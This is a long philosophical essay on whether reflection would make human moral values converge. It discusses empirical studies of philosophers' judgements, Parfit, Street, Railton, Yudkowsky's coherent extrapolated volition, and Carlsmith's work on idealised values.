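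The order in which philosophers read the dilemmas also seemed to affect their principles. Under the doctrine of double effect, harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect, which would explain why pushing is worse than switching. According to Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), 62 per cent of philosophers who read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who read Push first. The gap widened to 70 against 28 per cent when the order of a second pair of dilemmas favoured the same answer as the first.

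Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tried to eliminate the order effect. They tested 497 philosophers and 921 other academics. Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first dilemma, compared with 49 for the rest, but order influenced their answers just as much. Across both groups, 24 per cent rated Push and Switch as morally equal when Switch came first, and 45 per cent did when it came second. Order also had no less effect on philosophers who said they were experts on these problems or had held stable opinions about them.

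Wording mattered even more than order. Participants imagined a disaster and chose between saving some of the victims for certain and gambling on saving all or none. When the options described how many people would die, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32 per cent when equivalent options described how many would be saved.

However, the effect on principles did not reappear. Philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect at nearly the same rate in both orders, 59 and 62 per cent. This matters for convergence because a person who settles on a different principle will judge many other cases differently, while an unstable verdict about one case may have no further consequences.

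Other evidence suggests that philosophers are steadier than the trolley results imply. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five kinds of framing. One scenario asked whether a man should lure a shark away from five swimmers and toward a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more when the question mentioned saving the swimmers than when it mentioned killing the fisherman, but the wording had no significant effect on moral philosophers. Across all five scenarios, framing affected philosophers slightly less than laypeople, though the difference could have been due to chance. The 2020 survey of philosophers checked every pair of its 100 questions for order effects. It found a large effect for the trolley problem and only one other effect that was comparably clear.

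Order effects need not prevent agreement in the long run, because someone who thinks about the same cases repeatedly, in different orders, may correct for them. Order effects would do more harm if the first case to become famous shaped how a whole profession thought. The philosopher Michael Otsuka, commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, suggested that this may have happened with one variant of the trolley problem. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers on the problem and found no strong relationship between the order of the cases and the author's conclusion.

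### What discussion changes

In 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues brought together a representative sample of more than 500 American voters for a long weekend. The voters read balanced briefing papers, talked in small groups with moderators and questioned experts. On many of the issues that had most divided them, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together. For example, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries fell from about 80 per cent to about 40.

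The event, America in One Room, was a deliberative poll, which measures how informed discussion changes people's opinions about policy. A voter who stops supporting deportation may have learned what it would cost and still value national borders as much as before. The result therefore supports the claim that many political disputes are partly factual, but it provides little evidence about whether people's basic values would converge.

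Discussion can also drive people apart. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had liberals from Boulder, Colorado, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with one another, and had conservatives from Colorado Springs do the same. Afterward, people agreed more with members of their own group, but the liberal and conservative groups were further apart. If future communities reflect separately, each may mistake its growing agreement for progress toward the truth.

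An experiment at the University of California, Riverside, came closer to testing moral reflection. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. After a single class, 43 per cent of those who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the others. But the students who discussed meat had also read an article defending vegetarianism, so the experiment measured the effect of a case for one side, and most of them remained unpersuaded.

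Advice from AI systems raises the same difficulty. Sebastian Krügel and colleagues (2023) gave 767 Americans advice from an early version of ChatGPT about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice sometimes favoured the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it, and people's judgements tended to follow it, though most said they would have reached the same judgement without it. Newer systems may be more consistent, but if everyone consulted the same consistent adviser, their agreement would show only that the adviser was persuasive, unless there were independent reason to think it was right.

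All these experiments lasted between a few minutes and a few days, and each involved people from one country. They can show that information and discussion change minds, but not where centuries of reflection would lead. Forethought expects advanced AI to let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each as long as millions of years. It warns that people who start with different values, and approve of different ways of reflecting, could still reach different conclusions without making any factual or conceptual mistakes.

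### A young subject with few workers

Perhaps philosophers have not converged because they have barely started. Of the 41 notable philosophical thought experiments on Wikipedia's list, 28 date from after 1900 and 23 from 1960 or later, according to a count in Philosophical Multicore. But only three date from 1990 or later, which could mean that philosophers are running out of new ones or that a thought experiment takes decades to become well known.

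Few people have worked on the subject, either. If 2,000 people had worked full-time on secular moral philosophy for the past sixty years, they would have done 120,000 years of work. A million moral philosophers could do that much in about six weeks. Bostrom has also compared even the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy at all. If he is right, better minds might settle questions that we have been unable to answer.

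In reply to a comment on his essay, Dickens says he finds it pretty plausible that humanity could "solve ethics" within 50 to 100 years, even without human-level AI. Steady progress at that rate should already be visible. A moral theory with about 25 per cent support among philosophers would have to gain nearly 10 percentage points every eleven years to reach 90 per cent in 75 years. Between 2009 and 2020, none of the three theories gained even one point at the departments surveyed.

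But agreement can come suddenly. Most geologists rejected continental drift for half a century, then accepted it within about a decade, after new measurements of the sea floor showed that the crust was spreading. A survey of geologists in 1950 would have given little hint of that change. Moral philosophers could change their minds as quickly if they found equally decisive evidence, but they do not yet agree on what would count as decisive.

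## Convergence if there are moral truths

Moral realism alone does not imply that people will agree about morality. There is a truth about how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head when he died, but no amount of inquiry will get historians to agree on it. Realism supports the argument from moral progress only if people can find out what the moral truths are, reflection brings them closer to those truths even if they start far apart, and those who learn the truths want to act on them. If each of these three claims has a 70 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is 0.7³, or about 34 per cent.

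### Do the best moral theories agree?

Because Parfit thought that lasting disagreement would count against moral truth, he tried to show in *On What Matters* that moral philosophers disagree less than they seem to. As Baumann explains in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (2018), Parfit took three kinds of moral theory and revised each into what he considered its best form:

- Kantianism tells us to follow principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal.
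- Rule consequentialism tells us to follow the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them.
- Contractualism tells us to follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

Parfit argued that everyone has reasons to want the outcome that is best from an impartial point of view, and that no other reasons decisively outweigh these. He therefore thought that the principles that make things go best are the only principles that everyone could rationally will. These are also very likely to be the principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit concluded that Kantians, consequentialists and contractualists are "climbing the same mountain on different sides".

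Parfit's argument depends on his claim about reasons. Suppose the best rule for lifeboat crews is to save as many people as possible, and a crew following it saves five strangers while a man's daughter drowns. Parfit has to say that the father could rationally will everyone to accept this rule. Someone who thinks the father's reasons to save his daughter are decisive will deny this, and on that view Kantians and consequentialists would follow different principles.

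Critics from all three traditions complained that Parfit had misrepresented their own theory. If the theories agree only after one philosopher has revised them, their agreement is weak evidence that people reasoning independently would agree. Baumann objects that even if the theories agree about which acts are wrong, they disagree about why. Rival scientific theories can likewise fit all the same observations while giving contradictory explanations, and some philosophers of science take this as a reason not to believe any of the theories.

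Baumann's objection is a problem for Parfit's defence of realism, but it matters less for the argument about catastrophe, because people who agree about what to do can act together whatever their reasons. A bigger problem for that argument is that people can accept Parfit's principles and still disagree about which outcomes are best. A hedonist would choose rules that fill the future with pleasure, while someone who values knowledge and achievement would choose different ones. Each might think the other's future wasted most of what was possible.

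Parfit also predicted that people would have similar moral beliefs in ideal conditions, where they knew the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. The strength of this prediction depends on what counts as a distorting influence. Self-interest and wishful thinking are clear examples. But if anything that leads people to a false moral belief counts as a distortion, the prediction is true by definition and doesn't help us predict what real people will come to believe.

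Parfit later claimed that the mere possibility of disagreement in ideal conditions would challenge our beliefs much less than actual disagreement. *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), a blog post, objects that he gave no argument for this, and asks what new evidence we get when we learn that a view has actual advocates. One answer is that people's moral judgements may be like thermometer readings. If a thermometer as reliable as yours shows a different temperature, you should be less confident in your own reading, but you learn nothing from the fact that someone could have built a thermometer that disagrees with yours. This answer assumes that people's moral judgements are fairly reliable, which is part of what believers in convergence have to show.

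Even complete agreement on the moral truths might leave some choices open. Parfit said in *Responses* (2017) that some normative questions have no answer. If there is no fact about exactly how much pleasure makes up for an hour of agony, two ideal thinkers could know every moral truth and still choose different futures.

### The comparison with mathematics

*Should we expect moral convergence?* suggests that if moral truth attracted rational beings as strongly as mathematical truth does, they might reach the same views wherever they started. Mathematics seems to work this way. Around 1400, mathematicians in Kerala, in southern India, discovered that 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + … equals π/4. Europeans found the same series in the 1670s, apparently without knowing of the Indian work. The spread of abolition is weaker evidence of independent convergence because most of it came from one movement.

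Mathematicians agree because anyone with enough training can check each step of a proof. Some moral arguments can be checked in the same way. People who understand Harsanyi's theorem agree that its conclusion follows from its premises. People on all sides of Parfit's mere addition paradox can agree that its steps lead to the conclusion that the enormous population is better, but they disagree about which step to reject.

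Mathematicians also start from axioms they don't prove. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, can be neither proved nor refuted from the usual axioms, and mathematicians disagree about whether it is either true or false. But few need to settle it to do their work. In ethics, the disputed starting points include whose experiences matter and whether additional happy lives make the world better. The comparison with mathematics therefore gives us reason to expect agreement about what follows from a moral premise, but much less reason to expect agreement about which premises are true.

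### Learning from experience

People might not need to agree on premises if they could observe value directly. The early draft describes a view on which someone who experiences certain states can see that they are good. If she also wants to do what is right, she will see that she should create more of them. People with this motive who try a wide variety of experiences would then converge on the correct view. The draft calls this a favourite theory but says it is almost certainly wrong.

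A person in bliss may learn that bliss is good for her. It is less clear how she could learn from it that a stranger's bliss matters just as much, or that nothing except experience matters. Experiences can also change people's judgement. Someone taking heroin may be sure that nothing could be better, and think otherwise a year later. Few people would trust her earlier judgement more, even though she was in closer contact with the experience when she made it.

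Even if experience is a reliable guide, people may not explore enough. In the draft's example, some unusual state of matter produces experiences 100 times better than any other. A civilisation that never discovered it might fill the universe with the best experiences it knew and achieve only 1 per cent of the possible value.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that evolution gives us a reason to reject realism. Her argument has five steps:

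1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value.
2. Realists must say either that this influence is related to the moral truths or that it is not.
3. If it is unrelated, most of our moral beliefs are probably false.
4. If it is related, our ancestors must have survived partly because they could recognise moral truths, which is a poor scientific explanation.
5. Realism therefore can't explain how evolution has shaped our values, and we should instead think that what is valuable depends on what we value.

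In support of premise 1, Street points out that people nearly everywhere value their own survival, think they owe more to their children than to strangers, and want to return favours. Creatures with the opposite values would have left few descendants. She thinks natural selection shaped moral beliefs indirectly, by giving people basic tendencies, such as the urge to protect their young, that influenced the beliefs they later formed. If we had evolved to be more like lions, men might feel that killing another man's children was sometimes called for.

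To support premise 3, Street compares relying on evolved values to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. A realist may reply that we can correct our course through reflection. Street answers that we can only test moral judgements against other moral judgements, so if most of them are wrong to begin with, we would be using mostly mistaken judgements to correct each other.

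How much reflection helps depends on how reliable the initial judgements are. Suppose a person answers a yes-or-no moral question by going with the majority of 11 independent judgements. If each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time, and with 101 judgements about 98 per cent of the time. But if each judgement has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time. If many people each reasoned this way from 101 judgements, nearly all would agree in either case, so their agreement alone would not show whether they had found the truth.

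Realists therefore only have to show that our moral judgements are somewhat better than chance and that their errors are fairly independent, not that evolution gave us accurate moral beliefs. Huemer, for example, argues from history that our judgements are reliable. Independence may be harder to establish, because a single bias, such as favouring one's own group, can distort many judgements in the same way.

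Premise 4 concerns realists who think evolution favoured true moral beliefs. Street quotes Parfit's suggestion that humans may have evolved to respond to reasons, just as giraffes evolved long necks. She thinks a simpler explanation is that people who believed they should care for their children left more descendants because they cared for them, whether or not the belief was true. This also explains why people tend to treat outsiders worse, which many of us now think is a mistake. Failing to notice a predator can get an animal killed, but it is unclear how failing to notice a purely moral fact would.

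In one realist reply, *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts by arguing that the three main objections to it are flawed. The idea seems most plausible if moral facts are about something that affected survival, such as harm or cooperation.

Other realists say that moral knowledge is a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes, much as our ability to do astrophysics is. Street replies that grasping moral truths would take an ability as specialised as the eye, and that nothing so specialised arises by accident. She may overstate how specialised the ability must be. If the basic moral truths are few and simple, such as that one person's pain matters as much as another's, general reasoning might be enough to apply them. But realists would still have to explain how we recognise that these basic truths are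 true.

Some realists defend our moral beliefs by first assuming a moral truth, such as that pain is bad. Evolution made animals dislike pain because it usually accompanies injury. If pain is bad, our belief is correct, even though evolution favoured the dislike for a different reason. This defence assumes part of what it sets out to defend, but we also can't show that our eyes are reliable without relying on some of our senses. A bigger limitation for convergence is that the defence covers only the moral truths people already assume.

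Street argues that even pain doesn't support realism. Some patients report that after certain drugs or operations they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. If that sensation is still pain, it is hard to see why they have a reason to stop it. But if a sensation counts as pain only when the person dislikes it, its badness depends on that person's attitude, which contradicts realism as Street defines it.

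A realist can answer that moral truths must be independent of people's beliefs about what is good, but can depend on what people feel. It could then be objectively true that pain is bad for anyone who feels it, and humans, aliens and artificial minds might all discover this. But each could accept that its own pain is bad without caring about anyone else's.

### What persistent disagreement shows

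Many philosophers have thought that moral realism must be false if some moral disagreements are fundamental or intractable. Hassan calls this the Convergence Thesis, and both realists and anti-realists have held it. The argument is that if people could discover moral truths, those who had thought about them longest should agree. If they don't, their culture and evolutionary history may explain their beliefs better than moral truths do.

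One reply is that people who seem to disagree about morality often share values and disagree about something else. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* objects that this reply commits realists to an agreement on values that doesn't exist. Enoch concludes in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* that arguments based on disagreement itself have almost no weight against realism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, philosophers have also used moral disagreement to support realism. People who argue about whether abortion is wrong seem to think that at most one side is right, whereas people who like different flavours of ice cream usually don't.

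Even if disagreement doesn't refute realism, it can make convergence less likely. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that reflection reliably leads to moral truth. She would have expected a 30 per cent chance that moral philosophers would mostly agree by now if it does, and a 5 per cent chance if it doesn't. Since they don't mostly agree, her confidence that reflection is reliable should fall to 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.95), or about 42 per cent. If she had put the first chance at 90 per cent instead of 30, her confidence should fall to about 10 per cent. The lack of agreement is therefore weak evidence against convergence if moral philosophy has barely begun, and strong evidence if philosophers have already had enough time to agree.

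A further problem is that aliens or artificial intelligences who seem to disagree with us might be using a word that we translate as "good" for a very different property, rather than making a mistake about goodness. *Normative realism* examines whether realists can explain how people's moral words refer to the same property without assuming that they would agree in ideal conditions. If realists can't, beings who would never agree with us may not be talking about the same thing.

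### Knowing the truth and acting on it

Internalists think that a moral judgement motivates by itself, so someone who believes that stealing is wrong will be at least somewhat more reluctant to steal than she otherwise would be. Externalists think that it need not motivate, so someone could sincerely believe that stealing is wrong without being any more reluctant to steal.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill use this distinction to argue that realism doesn't make WAM-convergence likely. They think the correct moral view would probably strike most people as very weird, or even alien. If internalism is true, people may avoid learning moral truths that would make them act against their interests, just as some of us avoid being lectured about giving to charity. If externalism is true, people may learn the truth and not act on it, just as many of us believe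 we should give more to charity but don't.

For example, suppose if internalism is true, 40 per cent of powerful people let themselves learn the truth, and 90 per cent of those act on it. If externalism is true, 90 per cent learn the truth and 40 per cent of those act on it. Either way, only 36 per cent of powerful people act on the truth. Moorhouse and MacAskill still think WAM-convergence is more likely if realism is true than if it is false.

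Both parts of the argument have exceptions. People can avoid a moral truth on purpose only if they already suspect what it is, and they can't easily keep it from their children. And externalists claim only that moral beliefs don't have to motivate people. The belief that smoking causes cancer can't by itself make anyone quit, but the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to under 12 per cent in 2022, partly because people who learned of the danger already wanted to live. Externalists can similarly expect moral knowledge to motivate anyone who already wants to do what is right.

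Reason might also require people to care about what is right. Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that claims about what we have reason to do are true only if fully rational beings would converge in what they want. On this view, someone who knew the moral truth and didn't care would be irrational. But in *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), he says his original account of how we can rationally criticise what people want for its own sake was wrong. He thinks a better account may come from considering what it is to be an agent.

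The argument also needs the premise that the correct view would seem alien. Moorhouse and MacAskill's main reason is that, if realism is true, what morality requires need not match what people would have wanted anyway. This shows only that the truth could be alien. The early draft goes further. It argues that primates, rather than bees, lobsters or tigers, developed higher intelligence, and that all these animals have similar preferences compared with the range of possible preferences, so it would be very lucky if human preferences were close to the truth.

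This reasoning treats the moral truth as if it were chosen at random from all possible preferences. But if our values were no evidence of the truth, we would probably never learn it, so we would have no unwelcome truth to avoid or ignore. If our values are some evidence of the truth, it is probably not completely alien to us.

The correct moral view could still be partly alien to us. Quantum mechanics would have astonished Newton, but physicists reached it through ordinary measurements, and it agrees with his theory about the motion of billiard balls. The correct moral view might likewise agree with ours about murder and famine but seem bizarre when applied to digital minds or the size of future populations. Those differences would be enough to support Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument, since they think most of the future's value may depend on such questions.

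Views that seem alien at first can also become familiar. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. He could not have understood it in an afternoon, but many people understand it now, after thousands of years of gradual change. Their argument is therefore strongest if people have to make permanent choices soon after advanced AI gives them moral advice they can't follow, and weaker if society has centuries to absorb that advice.

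### Railton's naturalism

Convergence is easier to explain if moral truths are facts about people's interests. In "Moral Realism" (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton proposed, roughly, that an act is right if it would be rational for a fully informed society that gave equal weight to everyone's interests. Groups whose interests a society neglects tend to become discontented, and their unrest pressures the society to treat them better. Peasants who revolt because they are hungry can therefore move a society closer to the moral truth without having any views about moral philosophy.

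Neglecting people's interests has effects that others can notice, so Railton's theory avoids Street's objection that moral facts would make no difference to survival. But Street asks how we know that these facts about interests are the moral facts, since we would have to rely on our evolved judgements to decide. She also classifies Railton's account of what is good for an individual as anti-realist. On that account, a long life is good for Ann if a fully informed Ann would want her actual self to want it, and it would stop being good for her if her attitudes changed so that she no longer would. The account therefore relies on a form of idealised values.

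The social pressure works only if neglected groups can cause trouble. *Should we expect moral convergence?* notes that a theory like Railton's may depend on most agents having roughly equal physical and intellectual abilities, which may not be true in the far future. Chickens, for example, can't revolt, and a ruler with an army of obedient machines would have little to fear from people who did. According to Railton's theory, that ruler's society could remain unjust forever. If the correct moral view were whatever societies reliably converge on, such a regime could be right by definition.

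A commenter on the draft thought that convergence matters less if a theory like Railton's explains it than if people are discovering truths that don't depend on human attitudes or practices. One argument is that things matter thousands or millions of times more if there are such truths. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that there are, and that things matter 1,000 times as much if so. Then more than 99 per cent of what she expects to be at stake depends on that possibility, so even if convergence were certain on Railton's theory, that would hardly affect her decisions. The draft's author has some sympathy for this argument but says that defending it would take serious philosophical work. Someone who thinks suffering is equally bad whatever kind of fact makes it bad has no reason to accept the argument.

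## Convergence if values depend on the valuer

Even if there are no moral truths independent of what people want, people can be mistaken about what to value, because they are often mistaken about what they want. In Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his instructions without giving him what he wants. Later Fred decides to kill Steve. He tells himself that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, he would give up the plan and be horrified that he had made it.

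Anti-realists can use cases like these to explain moral error. They distinguish what a person values now from her idealised values, or what she would value after reflecting under ideal conditions. These conditions usually include knowing the facts, reasoning consistently and vividly imagining how her choices would affect others. On this view, something is good relative to her because she would value it after such reflection. Her moral beliefs improve as they get closer to her idealised values, so she can make moral progress even if no moral truth holds for everyone.

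A simpler anti-realist view is that one outcome is better than another if you prefer it now. Forethought points out that society would then converge on the correct view only if everyone came to share your present preferences. For anyone else, the correct view would depend on their own preferences, and most people care much more about whether they themselves starve than about whether people in general do. Idealised values leave more room for agreement, because people who want different things now might want the same things after reflection.

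On the idealising view, however, someone who valued suffering for its own sake, knew all the facts and had perfectly consistent desires would be making no mistake. An anti-realist could still oppose him, but not on the grounds that he had overlooked something.

### Lewis, Smith and Sobel on agreement

Philosophers developed theories of this kind partly to explain why moral beliefs influence what people do. Michael Smith begins his part of the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989) with three claims that each seem plausible but appear inconsistent: moral judgements express beliefs, anyone who makes one has some motive to act on it, and motives consist partly of desires. They seem to conflict because an ordinary belief, such as that it is raining, doesn't bring any particular desire with it. But if a moral belief is about what you would want if you were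 thinking better, it is easier to see why a rational person who holds it would start to want that thing.

In the same symposium, the philosopher David Lewis proposed that something is a value if "we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value it". What counts as a value then depends on who "we" are. If "we" means all humans, anything that humans would still disagree about valuing under ideal conditions is not a value. If "we" means only one community, there may be many more values, but they will differ between communities. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this lack of convergence a recurring problem for such theories.

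Suppose that after ideal reflection Ann would want to leave a wilderness alone, while Ben would want to fill it with happy people. According to notes at the start of *Should we expect moral convergence?*, Lewis would have liked to avoid making value relative to each person, but he left open whether this was possible. Smith's *The Moral Problem* ties reasons to convergence among fully rational beings, so if such beings would never converge, neither Ann nor Ben has a reason of this kind. Smith thought we could have some confidence that they would converge. In *From Valuing to Value*, David Sobel denies that convergence is likely but keeps the idealising view. On his view, Ann can have a reason to protect the wilderness and Ben can have a reason to settle it.

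If Smith is right that reasons require convergence but wrong to expect it, nobody has any such reason to do anything, including to prevent human extinction. Premise 1 of the argument from moral progress, that some moral views are better than others, would then fail along with premise 3. On Sobel's view, Ann's moral beliefs can still be better or worse by her own idealised standard, and she can have strong reasons to prevent extinction. But she can't assume that reflection will lead other people to want what she would want.

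### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's essay proposes a goal for a superintelligent AI. He distrusted giving the AI a short list of moral principles, because the programmers might choose the wrong ones and leave later generations unable to correct the mistake. Instead, the AI would predict what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", including how people would influence one another as they matured together. He called the result humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. "Coherent" means that the AI would act on people's extrapolated wishes only where those wishes agree.

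In this proposal a wish counts for less if the AI can't predict it reliably, if it conflicts with the person's other wishes, or if her present self could not understand it. Agreement also differs from a majority vote, because a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent.

People would need less agreement to stop the AI from doing something than to make it act. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

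If humanity's wishes diverge because it has not yet made some decision, the AI would leave the options open. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it would have to stop and fail "visibly and safely". Yudkowsky also allowed that different starting rules might lead to different stable results, each best by its own standard. He was content with that as long as people ended up somewhere good to live.

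He revised part of the proposal within two days. He had treated it both as a way to ask what humanity wants and as a description of the world people would live in afterwards. He decided that the rules for weighing agreement belonged mainly in the description of that world, because a requirement to compromise is almost impossible to remove if removing it also requires compromise.

The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says that one of the proposal's main problems is that human values may not converge. As Yudkowsky first described it, the AI would do less where people's extrapolated wishes disagreed. This would protect people from outcomes that nearly everyone would reject on reflection. But if those wishes agreed only on preventing murder and curing disease, the AI would do little else, and the rest of the future would depend on what people did for themselves.

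People with opposed values may also accept such a procedure because each expects it to favour them. Yudkowsky imagines unusually careful al-Qaeda programmers who fear they are making mistakes they can't see, and who look for a safeguard they would also want an atheist programmer to use. He thinks they would recommend something like his plan, expecting that people who knew more would embrace Islam. An atheist might accept the same plan, expecting those people to abandon religion. At least one side would be disappointed, so widespread willingness to trust reflection is weak evidence that reflection would produce agreement.

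### The argument from free parameters

A free parameter is a quantity that a theory leaves open, so people can set it differently without contradicting the theory. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that ethics has many free parameters, and that if anti-realism is true, there is no reason to expect people to set them all the same way. People have to decide which exact theory of wellbeing is right, whether anything besides wellbeing matters, and how much of one good makes up for the loss of another. If each additional amount of a good matters less than the last, they also have to decide how quickly the value of additional amounts falls.

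For example, suppose Nora and Omar both become hedonistic utilitarians. They agree that only pleasure and pain matter, that each person's pleasure and pain count equally, and that the best future is the one with the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. But Nora thinks the best possible experience is a deep serenity, while Omar thinks it is a kind of exhilaration that no existing brain could sustain. Each thinks the other's favourite is only a hundredth as valuable as their own. The table shows how they would rate four futures that use the same resources.

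| How the resources are used | Value to Nora | Value to Omar |
|---|---|---|
| All for serene minds | 100 | 1 |
| All for exhilarated minds | 1 | 100 |
| Half for each | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| All for minds that combine some of both | 30 | 30 |

More facts might not resolve Nora and Omar's disagreement. Scientists could tell them which brains or computers produce each experience with the fewest resources, and both could try the experiences themselves. A realist could say that one experience really is better and that either Nora or Omar is mistaken. If anti-realism is true, there is no such fact, and they could keep disagreeing without either being mistaken. Splitting the resources equally gives each of them just over half of what they want. But if ten equally powerful people each had a different favourite, an equal split would give each only 10 + 90 × 0.01 = 10.9 per cent of what they want.

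These results depend on how much Nora and Omar dislike each other's futures. If each thought the other's favourite was 90 per cent as good as their own, either could control everything and the other would lose only a tenth of the possible value. A free parameter causes serious conflict only if people care strongly about how others set it. Countries drive on different sides of the road, for example, but hardly anyone thinks that driving on the other side removes most of its value. The argument therefore depends both on a long list of open questions and on the psychological prediction that, after reflection, people would care intensely about differences that few of them have ever considered.

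### Carlsmith on choosing how to reflect

People can also reflect in different ways. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats the idealising view as roughly his best guess about what makes things valuable, but in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) he argues that it can't supply the authoritative standard some people hope for. Human brains contain a tangle of desires, habits and principles rather than a list of ultimate goals that reflection could read, and different ways of reflecting might turn the same tangle into different values.

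Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that contains no false statements or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She now thinks the novel would corrupt her, though after reading it she would think she had seen the truth. Whether her idealised values are egoistic may depend on whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel, and perhaps on which other books she reads first.

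She could choose whichever procedure would leave her fully informed, but no human brain could hold all the facts. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. This being compares the patterns to happiness but says they probably aren't conscious. The present Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies. He can't tell whether his enlarged self has understood something precious or has turned into an alien.

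Even complete information would not tell the altruist how to settle conflicts among her own values. Suppose she is choosing between two moral theories, where the first scores 9 out of 10 for fitting her intuitions and 3 for simplicity, and the second scores 5 and 8. If she gives intuitions 60 per cent of the weight, the first theory wins by 6.6 to 6.2, but if she weights intuitions and simplicity equally, the second wins by 6.5 to 6. Scientists can choose the weights that have led to accurate predictions, but if there is no independent moral truth, the altruist has nothing comparable to predict.

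Her present attitudes toward reflection might determine the weights, but these attitudes can also conflict or be mistaken, and it is unclear why they should have special authority. If someone wants a colleague to suffer and also wants to be rid of that desire, both are desires, so we need a reason why the second should take priority.

She also can't appeal to the procedure she would choose after ideal reflection, because she would first have to know which kind of reflection is ideal. Carlsmith compares this to choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. Almost any procedure could also pass the test of being endorsed by the people who go through it. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would be glad of the brainwashing, because it taught her to make paperclips.

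Carlsmith concludes that choosing how to reflect is partly an act of valuing, and that nobody has to accept the result. One of his friends was distressed that his own idealised self might turn out like the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self's values.

An anti-realist might avoid all this by declaring one way of reflecting correct for everyone. *Should we expect moral convergence?* objects that such a standard would be as mysterious as the moral truths she wanted to avoid. The objection seems too strong when applied to logic and evidence, which a person can accept as standards for everyone without believing in moral truths. But logic and evidence alone can't settle how much weight to give intuitions, or whether to read the novel.

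If a single person could reach several sets of idealised values, different people will presumably reach at least as many. But Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would want to fill the universe with helium or torture cats. Deferring to any of these selves might still be better than acting on his present values without further thought.

### Is partial agreement enough?

Humans share many evolved attitudes, such as love for their children and resentment of unfair treatment, and would probably keep many of them after reflection. Reflection may also lead people with different goals to similar rules. A society devoted to building cathedrals and one devoted to planting gardens would both do better if their members kept promises and didn't steal. But the two societies could agree on those rules and still disagree about whether to build cathedrals or plant gardens. Moorhouse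 and MacAskill compare relying on shared human preferences to expecting two people to pick the same needle from an astronomically large haystack.

People who never agree can still bargain. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of utopia, and a minority wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get almost everything they want. Nora and Omar can't bargain as well because they want the same resources for incompatible purposes. In one of Forethought's examples, two people both value worship but worship different gods, and a third cares mostly about the environment. Each worshipper would probably gain more by trading with the environmentalist than with the other worshipper. Reflection that brings people's values closer without making them the same could therefore leave them with less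 to gain from trade.

Someone might also be content with what other people would conclude after careful reflection, even if she would conclude something else. If Nora cares mainly that whoever shapes the future has thought hard and acted in good faith, Omar's future may be nearly as good for her as her own. But she would probably not feel the same about the future of someone who reflected just as carefully and decided to fill galaxies with statues of himself. Deferring to others also becomes riskier for her as her own values become more settled.

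Many people might not defer even to the views they themselves would reach after reflection. Forethought describes someone buying a birthday present for his partner who suspects that years of moral reflection would leave him unable to justify putting her interests above a stranger's. He would probably still buy the present. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would reject the idea of such reflection, expect it not to change their views, or find their reflective selves unpleasantly alien.

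The remaining disagreement matters more if only a narrow range of futures is very good. If anti-realism is true, how narrow that range is also depends on the valuer. Very few futures would satisfy Nora if she would want as much serenity as the universe can hold. But if she would want safety for her family, freedom for her neighbours and an end to cruelty, many futures would satisfy her, and rough agreement might be enough.

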